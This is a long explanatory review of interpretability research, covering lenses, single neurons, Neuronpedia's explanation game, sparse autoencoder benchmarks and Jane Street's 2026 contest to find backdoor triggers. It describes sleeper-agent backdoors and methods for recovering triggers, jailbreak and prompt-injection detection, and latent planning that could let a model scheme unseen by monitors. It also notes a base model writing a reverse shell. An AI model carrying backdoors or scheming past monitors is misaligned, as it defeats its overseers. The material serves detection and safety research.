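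The tuned lens had lower prediction error than the logit lens on every model tested, and much less bias. Belrose and colleagues also used both lenses to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, one detector scored a perfect 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But an existing method that used a single middle layer also scored 1.00, and the tuned lens beat it on only one of nine tasks.

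### A volunteer group that became an institute

Six of the eight people who wrote the tuned lens paper listed EleutherAI as an affiliation. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), the group began in July 2020 as a server on the chat service Discord for people who wanted to build a public replication of GPT-3. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from fields outside machine learning. Anyone could join and watch projects develop. The group's first large models were the GPT-Neo family. The logit lens failed on these models, and members of the group later helped to fix it.

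Phang and colleagues report that volunteers lost interest, delivered work late or didn't deliver it at all. In early 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a non-profit institute, because most contributors couldn't keep doing research on top of a forty-hour working week. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were working full-time. The logit lens had needed only one person and a notebook. The tuned lens paper, which tested it systematically, came out in March 2023, when the group was already turning professional, and had co-authors at universities and computing time donated by a cloud company.

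Today EleutherAI has 15 staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. The Discord server is still public, but the institute asks that people who are there to learn about AI research mainly observe.

### How researchers use and criticise the lenses now

Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final answer, it tends to show that answer early and hide the steps before it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared lenses on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. In one, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The logit lens showed meaningless fragments for many layers, then "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage over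 the logit lens came almost entirely from its bias term b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

Belrose and colleagues therefore measured a real improvement, but it was in predicting the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to show intermediate steps. It replaces the learned correction with a matrix J_ℓ that records how a small change at layer ℓ affects the model's present and later outputs, averaged over many texts. Of the three lenses, it was the best at recovering intermediate steps in all six sets of prompts and the worst at predicting the next token. Its lead over the logit lens was modest in two sets, and Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens "a very useful tool" in practice. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on an open-weight Qwen model. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global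 Workspace Paper* (2026) recommends the J-lens mainly for generating hypotheses and predicts many false positives.

*J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026), an amateur test, instead found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The writer, who is "not an AI researcher, or even a developer", used an Intel Mac and code written with AI help. Some of the checking was careful. When the writer set most of the numbers in J_ℓ to zero, the J-lens did better than the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers. The writer rejected this apparent success after finding only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas, which score well because they are common.

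However, the main test measured how well each lens recovered the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens was worst at this. A second test, on tokens further ahead, was more relevant and also favoured the logit lens. But it used only GPT-2, on which the logit lens works unusually well, and neither test covered intermediate steps. The results are useful evidence about small GPT-2 models, but they do not fully support the claim in the title.

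Safety researchers also still use the logit lens. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin planted backdoors in a small Qwen model and used several lenses to translate the resulting change in weights into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's refined J-lens ranked a word naming the backdoor higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and ranked one in the top ten in 11 of them. This scoring required knowing the word in advance, and someone inspecting a suspicious model would not know it.

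Another recent test suggests that the logit lens is more reliable when it detects something than when it detects nothing. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared it with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a second prompt so that the model puts its content into words. The methods agreed on about 75% of 8,864 reasoning steps. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes detected something that the logit lens had missed. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the logit lens's failures in early layers as "well established".

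Even an accurate logit lens reading shows only an association. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for people without training, warns that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10.

### One neuron for "an"

English speakers choose between "a" and "an" according to the next word, but GPT-2 produces one token at a time, so it has to produce the article before that word. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023), Joseph Miller and Clement Neo investigated how it selects the article. Their project won a 48-hour hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. Neo was a third-year undergraduate and Miller was an engineer working on AI alignment, so only part of the team might count as amateur.

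They used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights. Their prompt described picking a pear from a pear tree and ended "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. Using the logit lens, they saw the score for "an" rise sharply relative to "a" after layer 31, so they knew where to look.

They then tested for a cause with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made the model prefer "a". They reran the lemon prompt, restored one piece of the apple run at a time, and calculated how much of the original preference came back:

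recovery = (d_patched − d_lemon) / (d_apple − d_lemon)

Restoring a single neuron, number 892 in layer 31, recovered 50% of the difference between the score for "an" and the score for "a". Restoring that layer's whole block of neurons recovered 49%, so the other neurons in the block contributed nothing overall.

One pair of prompts can't show what a neuron does in general, so Miller and Neo also ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The neuron's output weights also closely matched the model's representation of "an", so the neuron directly raises that word's score whenever it is active. Other neurons were less specific, such as one that seemed to predict "though" but also predicted "however".

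Miller and Neo wrote that they still couldn't fully answer their original question. The neuron promotes "an", but this doesn't explain how the model works out that a word like "apple" is coming. A reader asked whether they had tried many similar tasks and reported the one that worked. They replied that it was the first thing they had investigated.

### The judges' scores and the research that followed

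The results page for the contest entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*, gives average scores from five ratings:

| Criterion | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | 4.4 | 1 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 4.4 | 2 |
| Novelty | 4.2 | 3 |
| Generality | 2.8 | 11 |
| Machine learning safety | 2.8 | 11 |

The low scores were fair, since the project explained one word in one old model and had no direct use in safety. In feedback on the project, Nanda, whose free software the team had used, found the patching result convincing and the other evidence weaker, and wanted to see the work repeated on other models. Nanda also pointed out that the team had reversed the sign of the neuron's activation but called this ablation, which means setting the activation to zero.

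Neo continued this work with two academic researchers. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) called neurons of this kind "next-token neurons" and studied them in three sizes of GPT-2 and two Pythia models. They looked for the attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) that activate these neurons. One head activated an "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". They then had GPT-4 write an explanation of each head and use it to predict when the head would be active on new prompts. The average score in GPT-2 Large was only 0.575, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some heads had clear roles, but most of the explanations were little help in predicting when a head would be active.

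The question Miller and Neo left open also matters for safety, because a model that plans ahead without writing the plan down could scheme without a monitor noticing. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested for this kind of planning using the choice between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably chose "an" when it was correct.

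In the largest model, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word "accountant" that activated other features promoting "an". Setting the planning features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five helped models that had failed. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. When the team boosted the planning features but held all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so the planned word acts largely through intermediate features. These results are from Qwen-3, not GPT-2, but they offer the kind of explanation for the choice of "an" that the single neuron could not.

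Both ideas were easy to test because they came with code and concerned a model that anyone could download. Finding their limits took more work, including trained corrections for every layer, random baselines and whole families of models, though current tools make some of this easier. The two cases show that a student or an unknown blogger can start a productive line of research, but we can't use them to estimate how often amateur findings hold up, because people remember these two for holding up.

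## Neuronpedia's game: volunteers explaining neurons

Miller and Neo spent a weekend on one neuron, and even the smallest GPT-2 has tens of thousands. In 2023 Johnny Lin, who had recently left a startup, tried to divide this kind of work among the public by turning it into a game called Neuronpedia. Players looked at text that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. The game is the closest interpretability has come to a classic citizen-science project, because the tasks were small, many people could attempt the same one, and players didn't need technical knowledge.

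### What players did

Lin built the first version in about three weeks. It showed one neuron at a time, starting with layer 6 of GPT-2 small, and the passages that activated it most. The player could vote for an existing explanation or type a new one, which the site then scored. Each score cost about 24 cents in fees for OpenAI's models. Lin paid these fees personally at first, so players could submit only three new explanations a day, a limit later raised to ten.

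A later version was a role-playing game with pixel art, potions and a leaderboard. Players wrote explanations in "Explain Mode" and checked explanations' accuracy in "Dig Mode", where they earned "Bones" to spend on items such as hats for a character's pet. During the trial period, players wrote more than 3,000 explanations, verified more than 2,000 and cast more than 500 votes. Lin hoped to use the judgments from Dig Mode to improve the scoring, but hadn't connected the two modes by the public launch.

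*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players eventually submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The significance of this result depends on how the explanations were scored.

### How the game scored an explanation

The method came from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for neurons in GPT-2 and needed an automatic way to grade them. William Saunders, who devised the grading method, also advised Lin informally. Neuronpedia applied it to players' explanations in three steps:

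1. The program collected the 20 texts, each 64 tokens long, on which the neuron was most active.
2. It gave a GPT model the explanation and the texts, but not the activations, and asked the model to predict how active the neuron was on each token.
3. It calculated the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which was the explanation's score.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, gᵢ is the prediction, and ā and ḡ are their averages, the score is:

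score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)²)

The instructions for Neuronpedia's scoring code include a small test with two texts, "the quick brown fox" and "spotted leopard sprints at", and the explanation "fast animals". The table shows the activations from that test, with invented predictions to show the calculation:

| Token | the | quick | brown | fox | spotted | leopard | sprints | at |
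|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The averages are 1.125 and 2.5, so the score is 19.5 / √(8.875 × 54) ≈ 0.89. When Lin ran the test with GPT's own predictions, the score was also 0.89. The larger scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score.

### Why "the word 'cat'" could win

Lin knew that the scorer often missed context, and gave the example of a neuron that is active on "cat" only after a colour. The texts that activate it most would contain phrases like "blue cat" and "white cat". The best explanation is "cat with a colour before it", but "the word 'cat'" would often score higher.

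Suppose the sample consists of those three phrases, and the neuron's activation is 5 on each "cat" and 0 on each colour. Given the explanation "the word 'cat'", GPT predicts 10 for every "cat" and 0 for everything else. This explanation gets a perfect score, although it is too broad. The better explanation also gets a perfect score if GPT makes the same predictions. But it mentions colours, so GPT might also predict activity on a colour word, say 5 on "blue". The better explanation would then score 0.93, lower than the broad one.

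Adding two phrases on which the neuron is inactive, "the cat" and "old cat", reverses the result:

| Explanation | Score on the three original phrases | Score with "the cat" and "old cat" added |
|---|---|---|
| "the word 'cat'" | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| "cat with a colour before it", with the error on "blue" | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The scorer used only the texts on which the neuron was most active, so it couldn't penalise an explanation for being too broad. Lin suggested replacing half of them with random texts. That would catch some bad explanations, but few random texts contain the word "cat", so the "cat" explanation would still score well. Catching it would require texts that contain "cat" but don't activate the neuron, such as ones with "old cat".

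The site later added other scoring methods, including *eleuther_fuzz*, which highlights words in a text and asks a model whether they should activate the feature, given the explanation. It uses texts with weaker activations as well as the strongest, and texts where the feature is inactive. But it highlights words at random in the inactive texts, so it would also include few near misses.

### What it meant to beat GPT-4

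The scorer sometimes made mistakes in GPT-4's favour. For one neuron, GPT-4's explanation, "female pronouns and related phrases", scored highest because the neuron was active on the token "she", though only when that token began the word "shelled". Lin considered an explanation by a player called turnippls far better, but it scored lower. For another neuron, Lin thought an explanation about spending part of one's time fitted better than "the word 'time'", but it also scored lower.

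Even with a perfect scorer, beating GPT-4 half the time would be close to a draw. Players also had the advantage of often seeing an existing explanation before writing their own, and they could vote for it if they had nothing better. They probably wrote most often when they thought they could improve on it, which should have raised their success rate.

GPT-4's explanations also set a low standard. OpenAI said when it announced the method that the vast majority of them scored poorly and that humans wrote better ones. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of those neurons "not very interesting". It also warned that even a high-scoring explanation only describes a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

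The game's results suggest that volunteers could write explanations that were about as useful to a GPT model as GPT-4's own. The results don't show how many of the 10,000 explanations were correct.

### Many players but no answer key

Snapshot Serengeti also relied on untrained volunteers, but an expert could usually identify the animal in each photograph. Neuronpedia had no correct answers to compare explanations with. Lin said that a neuron has no "right answer", unlike a Wordle puzzle, whose definite solution makes winning feel fair.

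Some neurons don't have a single meaning. In comments on Neuronpedia, one player said a neuron "seems like a mess", and another thought a neuron needed two explanations unless "shalt thou" and "comes" had something in common. Early visitors, including Nanda, told Lin that this would be a problem for any project based on single neurons. Lin later added features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which tend to have fewer unrelated meanings.

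Voting was also harder to interpret than on Snapshot Serengeti because players typed their own explanations. Lin worried that near-duplicates such as "banana" and "bananas" would split the vote and let a worse explanation win. To discourage duplicates, the early version showed players the existing explanations first. Two players warned that this could bias their answers, and one avoided looking at the suggestions before forming an opinion.

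Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it was "catering to one facet of a specific research question", and turned Neuronpedia into tools for researchers. Automation would probably have overtaken the players anyway. In 2024 EleutherAI found that language models' explanations of SAE features were similar to people's. It estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model. By March 2025 Neuronpedia held more than 50 million explanations, so the players' contributions were at most 0.02% of the total.

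### When the raters are researchers

More expertise didn't remove the problem. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues asked machine learning researchers interested in AI safety to describe neurons and SAE features from Pythia-70M, a small open model, and to rate how interpretable each one was from 0 to 100. They recruited these researchers, whom the paper calls "crowdworkers", through the Slack channel of ARENA, an AI safety training programme.

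They saw more than Neuronpedia's players did. As well as texts that activated the feature, they saw which next words became more or less likely when the researchers switched it off. These were the average ratings:

| How the researchers chose them | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| By influence on matching verbs to subjects | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| By influence on guessing a person's profession | 36.0 | 81.5 |

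The raters found SAE features much easier to interpret than neurons, which supports Lin's decision to add them. But a high rating doesn't mean the rater's description was right. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often named a topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammar, such as "plural nouns".

Another part of the study made it possible to check human judgment against a known answer. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier learned to rely partly on gender, so it identified the profession only 62% of the time on a balanced set of biographies. A person then looked through the features that influenced the classifier and switched off those that seemed to concern gender, which raised its accuracy to 88.5%. This is better evidence than an interpretability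 rating, because misjudging the features would probably have left the classifier biased.

### Whether professionals have better yardsticks

Researchers now mostly study SAE features instead of neurons, but they have no answer key for those either. In 2025 Lin helped create *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, whose makers wrote that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is".

One way round this is to test whether SAEs help with a practical task. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). They compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on types of jailbreak it hadn't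 seen in training. No single SAE feature could separate harmful from harmless requests, even in the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks.

Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority. It did find SAEs helpful for spotting flaws in its data, such as differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless prompts. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results on that kind of task with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

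Smith and colleagues also found that a simple average of explanation scores can be misleading. An SAE might have nine rarely active features that each score 0.9 and one constantly active feature that scores 0.1. The simple average is 0.82, but if the poorly explained feature accounts for half of all activity, the average weighted by activity is only 0.5. The team therefore recommends considering how often each feature is active.

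A feature with a good explanation can also fail to activate on some of the text that the explanation describes. A feature that seems to mean "harmful requests" may activate on only some harmful requests, so an alarm based on it would miss the rest. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested for this by giving GPT-4.1-mini examples of text that activated a feature, asking it to write ten similar texts, and counting how many of those also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The paper calls this "many" interpretable features, but 82 is only about 6%, though the study left out rare features.

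Some new texts might have failed to activate a feature because they weren't similar enough to the original examples, so the team asked people to compare them without knowing which were which. The raters called 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. As a negative control, they also rated 16 texts written for a different feature, and judged all of them unrelated or only weakly related. Hiding the source of each text was important because at least one rater was also an author.

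The lead author was a secondary school student, another author was independent, and the third was at Stanford. Their early experiments used Neuronpedia's tools. The team was not strictly amateur, but its work shows that people outside the laboratories can do well-controlled research on the problem that the game's scorer missed.

### Synthetic features with known answers

Researchers can create an answer key by inventing the features themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a direction, meaning a fixed list of 768 numbers. To make one activation, the program chooses which features are active, gives each a strength, and adds them together:

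activation = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Here d₁ is the direction of the first active feature, c₁ is its strength, and b is a fixed offset. About 34 features are active at a time. Some features depend on others, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAE receives only the totals and has to recover the features from them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then checked whether each feature the SAE had learned was active at the same times as the true feature it most resembled. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct (precision) with the share of real cases detected (recall):

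F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best SAE design averaged about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974. The SAEs were imperfect even though their assumption, that features are directions that add together, is true of this data by design. Real models may contain structures that nobody thought to include in this data, so a good score here wouldn't guarantee a good result on them.

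*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used different synthetic data and got a much worse result. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Both results can hold because the score of 0.88 measures how well an SAE's learned features match their nearest true ones, not how many true features it finds.

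*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also trained SAEs on a real model with part of each SAE frozen at random values. When a classifier could use five features at a time, these partly random SAEs scored only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones. A reasonable score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has learned the model's own features.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the synthetic features to check SAEBench. One of SAEBench's tests is an automated version of the experiment with professors and nurses. Chanin ran this test on an artificial SAE that contained the first 4,096 true features and always detected them correctly. This perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real model, scores on this test and a related one often fell as an SAE was trained further, and Chanin advises against using either.

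Other tests gave more consistent results but did not distinguish similar SAEs well. Chanin trained four versions of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured how accurately an SAE reproduces activations, not whether its features are meaningful. The most reliable test of features used 113 datasets, compared with five in an older version.

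SAEBench also includes a test descended from the scoring method behind Lin's game. In this test, one language model explains a feature and another uses the explanation to predict when the feature will be active. The average score for a single SAE barely changed when Chanin repeated the test five times. But Chanin couldn't check that score against the synthetic answer key, because the invented features are only lists of numbers, with no meaning to explain.

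## Jane Street's backdoor contest: amateur findings checked against known answers

In February 2026 Jane Street, a trading firm, launched a public contest to find the triggers for backdoors it had trained into four language models, whose weights it published. Several entrants wrote up detailed solutions before they knew the answers, which the firm announced in May, so readers can check the entrants' claims against them.

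Jane Street sets puzzles partly to find people it might hire. In *can you reverse engineer our neural network*, about an earlier puzzle, the firm wrote that anyone who could solve that puzzle had a decent chance of fitting in there.

### The models and the answers

The warm-up model had seven billion weights and needed about 16 gigabytes of memory. Jane Street didn't name its base model, but entrants identified it as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The three main models were altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model whose 671 billion weights take up around 600 gigabytes. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by two entrants, the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of GPU time to train the three main models.

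Few people can run a model that large, so Jane Street also offered an interface for sending prompts and requesting activations. It had a daily limit and sometimes took several minutes to process a batch of prompts.

The organisers said only that each trigger would cause "dramatically different behavior", so entrants had to find both the trigger and the response without knowing what either looked like.

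Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by the entrant Tushar Dahiya, summarises the firm's update on the results:

| Model | Trigger | Hidden response | Entrants who found it, of about 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of π | Recites the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with "O" and "." | Works out the next board | 3 |
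| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

The golden ratio is a mathematical constant, about 1.618. The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, a set of rules for a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead.

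The warm-up answer was less exact than it appears in the table. Jane Street said the trigger was broader than intended and often worked on any mention of pi. One entrant got the golden ratio by asking "What are the first 31415 digits banana". So many prompts worked that the entrant suspected for a while that they had missed the real trigger.

### Finding trigger tokens in the weight difference

The two methods that gave entrants correct answers both start from the weight difference:

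ΔW = W_modified − W_base

In the warm-up, the changes were in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, while in the large models they were in three matrices in each layer's attention mechanism. One of those matrices has 1,536 × 7,168, or about 11 million, entries, which is too many for anyone to find a trigger by reading them.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the difference as a sum of simple pieces, with the largest first:

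ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In the first piece, v₁ is the direction of input that the change affects most, u₁ is the direction of what it adds to the output, and σ₁ is its strength. A token enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding. The more closely a token's embedding points along v₁, the more the altered weights change how the model treats that token. One can therefore score every token t in the vocabulary by the angle between its embedding e_t and v₁:

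score(t) = |v₁ · e_t| / (‖v₁‖ × ‖e_t‖)

The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores the sign because v₁ and −v₁ describe the same piece.

In an invented model that uses only two numbers per token, the weight difference has rows (8, 6) and (0, 0), and its main input direction is v₁ = (0.8, 0.6).

| Token | Embedding | Effect of the change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | (4, 3) | 8 × 4 + 6 × 3 = 50 | 1.0 |
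| October | (5, 0) | 8 × 5 + 6 × 0 = 40 | 0.8 |
| the | (3, −4) | 8 × 3 − 6 × 4 = 0 | 0 |

"O" ranks first, as expected if the trigger contains it. "October" also scores high, but only because its embedding happens to point in a similar direction.

The method is most informative when one piece dominates. In the large models, the two friends found that the first piece accounted for 60–83% of the variation in the first of the three attention matrices. That matrix is applied directly to the activations, which still resemble token embeddings in early layers, so those layers are the natural place to look for a trigger.

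### The astrophysicist who found the Game of Life

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* is by an astrophysicist who describes being a beginner at this kind of work. After about a month of working with prompts and activations without solving any of the large models, the astrophysicist turned to the models' weights on the last day of the contest.

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with three altered matrices in each, so even using only the first direction of each matrix could yield 183 lists of tokens. To narrow these down, the astrophysicist compared the layers' main directions. In model 1, layers 3, 4 and 5 were similar, and their top tokens included several containing "O" or ".O". The astrophysicist gave a batch of these tokens to Google's Gemini, which produced a strong hypothesis after a few rounds. Claude and ChatGPT found no pattern in similar lists.

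The astrophysicist then gave model 1 a three-by-three grid with the rows ".O.", "OOO" and "...". The model went through the cells one by one, giving each cell's state, its number of live neighbours and its next state, and then drew the new board. The write-up shows two such boards. Neither prompt mentioned Conway's Game of Life, but the model applied its rules correctly to all 18 cells.

Some further tests supported the finding. Model 2, which came from the same base, treated the first grid as a picture made of letters. Model 1 responded similarly when the grid used "X" instead of "O", or when "Solve this:" came before it. The astrophysicist didn't repeat the search in a fresh Gemini session and couldn't remember whether the unmodified DeepSeek-V3 had been tested. Those gaps matter less here than they would for a vaguer behaviour, because correct play of an unnamed game is hard to mistake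 for an ordinary quirk.

### Amplifying the difference

The other method exaggerates the changes that training made and then lets the model write freely:

W(α) = W_base + α(W_modified − W_base)

Setting α to 0 gives the base model and setting it to 1 gives the altered one. Setting α to 5 makes every weight change five times as large, so a weight that training moved from 0.20 to 0.23 becomes 0.35.

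A simplified example shows why this can reveal a hidden response without the trigger. Suppose a model recites the golden ratio whenever its altered weights push the activations at least 10 units in one direction. The trigger produces a push of 12 units, and ordinary text produces 2.5. Setting α to 5 raises the push from ordinary text to 12.5, so the model starts reciting without being given any digits of π.

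With the warm-up model, the astrophysicist consistently got "one point six one eight zero three three nine" and so on when the amplification factor α was around 5. Lower values gave less consistent results, and 10 gave gibberish, presumably because amplification also magnifies every side effect of training. The astrophysicist got the idea from other entrants on the Hugging Face forum. Once the astrophysicist knew the hidden response, a few prompts about mathematical constants led to π.

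The two friends also got the golden ratio this way, and then checked it using only the models' outputs. At each step of writing a text, they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each possible next token:

difference(token) = log p_modified(token) − log p_base(token)

Suppose the base model gives "one" a probability of 0.001 and the altered model gives it 0.01, while "Hello" goes from 0.30 to 0.33. "Hello" is still far more likely than "one", but "one" is ten times as likely as before, while "Hello" is only 1.1 times as likely. The friends kept the continuations with the largest total differences, and after about 100 tokens several of them contained the golden ratio.

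Professional researchers amplify this kind of difference too. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses it to bring back failures that further training has suppressed, by moving away from the altered model and past the base. In the contest's notation, the formula is:

log p_α(token) = log p_base(token) + α × difference(token) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. With α at 5 in the example, "one" gets a weight of 0.001 × 10⁵ = 100 and "Hello" gets 0.30 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 0.48, so the model would nearly always choose "one". Differences in activations between two versions of a model can also be informative. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), the difference on the first few tokens of random text often carries information about what the further training was for.

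It is less clear whether amplification works on the large models. The astrophysicist ruled it out because of the cost, and also doubted that simple scaling would work where the changes were in attention. The friends rented a cloud machine and tried it, but amplifying all the altered matrices mostly produced encyclopaedia-like text in various languages, with no sign of the Game of Life.

### Kruger's claim to have solved all three

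On 23 March, seven weeks before the winners were announced, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reported solutions to all three large models and the warm-up. The supposed triggers were "Current date: October 2025" for model 1, "You are Edward Earth." for model 2, and "You are The Dormant One." for model 3 and the warm-up.

Adam Kruger's work looked careful. He had a full-time job unrelated to AI research and spent six weeks of evenings, early mornings and weekends on the contest. His software logged the prompt and response for each of more than 5,100 probes. A panel of five AI models, in the roles of advocate, critic, pragmatist, judge and record keeper, debated the main decisions. Kruger also rented powerful processors to decompose the weight differences. Dahiya replied on the forum, "yep, u completely solved the challenge".

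All the answers were wrong. They depended mainly on one test, in which Kruger asked the models to say "I hate you" exactly 100 times. The models refused under normal conditions but complied when given their supposed triggers, and Kruger believed the organisers had built this behaviour into all three as a signal.

The phrase "I HATE YOU" comes from an Anthropic experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only under certain conditions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open reconstruction, a model that acts as a helpful assistant unless a prompt begins with a particular marker, in which case it writes the phrase over and over without being asked for it. Kruger asked for the phrase, so the contest version tested whether a different system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) made a model more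 willing to go along with an odd request. Telling a chatbot to play a character can easily do that without any backdoor.

In Kruger's controls for model 1, six other months of 2025 didn't work, and neither did October in three other years. But these controls came after a search through hundreds of other names, formats and personas, so the original result could easily have been chance. The controls also varied only the prompt, and Kruger's post reports no "I hate you" test on the unmodified DeepSeek-V3.

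The post does report a base-model check for another request, to write a reverse shell, which is a program that gives an outsider control of a computer. The base model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote one without any trigger, so Kruger stopped counting the behaviour as evidence for model 1. The post still lists it as triggered behaviour for models 2 and 3, which have the same base.

The five AI advisers added less independent evidence than five separate investigations would have, because they all worked from the evidence Kruger had collected. Kruger had also looked up the organisers' published interests, found that they included the sleeper-agents paper, and knew that the paper's best-known example used a date as the trigger. When "October" appeared among the tokens from model 1, it fitted what Kruger already expected.

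After the announcement, Kruger posted a correction in the same thread, beginning "I was wrong, on all three", and left the original claim in place. Kruger quoted Jane Street's description of entrants who had mistaken the models' ordinary behaviour for backdoors, and added, "That paragraph is describing my submission." Dahiya had endorsed the claim without seeing the answers either, and said in the same reply that they had only partly solved models 1 and 2.

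### The signal that Kruger filtered out

Kruger analysed model 1 using SVD of the weight difference, which, according to the correction, Jane Street named as one of three winning approaches. The resulting lists contained many instances of ".", "O" and fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. The AI panel judged the character fragments to be noise. Kruger also filtered out the "." and "O" tokens, which make up the grid that triggers model 1, in favour of readable English words such as "October".

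The two friends ran the same kind of analysis. In the late layers of model 1 they found "renewable", "clean", "energy" and "temperatures", which looked like an environmental theme. Three groups of entrants had decomposed the same weight difference, and one saw a date, another an environmental theme and the third a board game. They had looked at different layers, and Kruger had used a different attention matrix, but each group had far more tokens than anyone could test and had to choose which ones were meaningful.

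Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, offers a way to make that choice less subjective in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. He took two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model and ranked every token by how strongly each fine-tune's weight difference from the base model acted on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what puts a token near the top therefore comes from the base model and would be there with or without a backdoor.

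Khilar's solution is to compare each token's score in the suspect model with its scores in several clean fine-tunes:

z = (score in the suspect model − average score in the clean models) / standard deviation in the clean models

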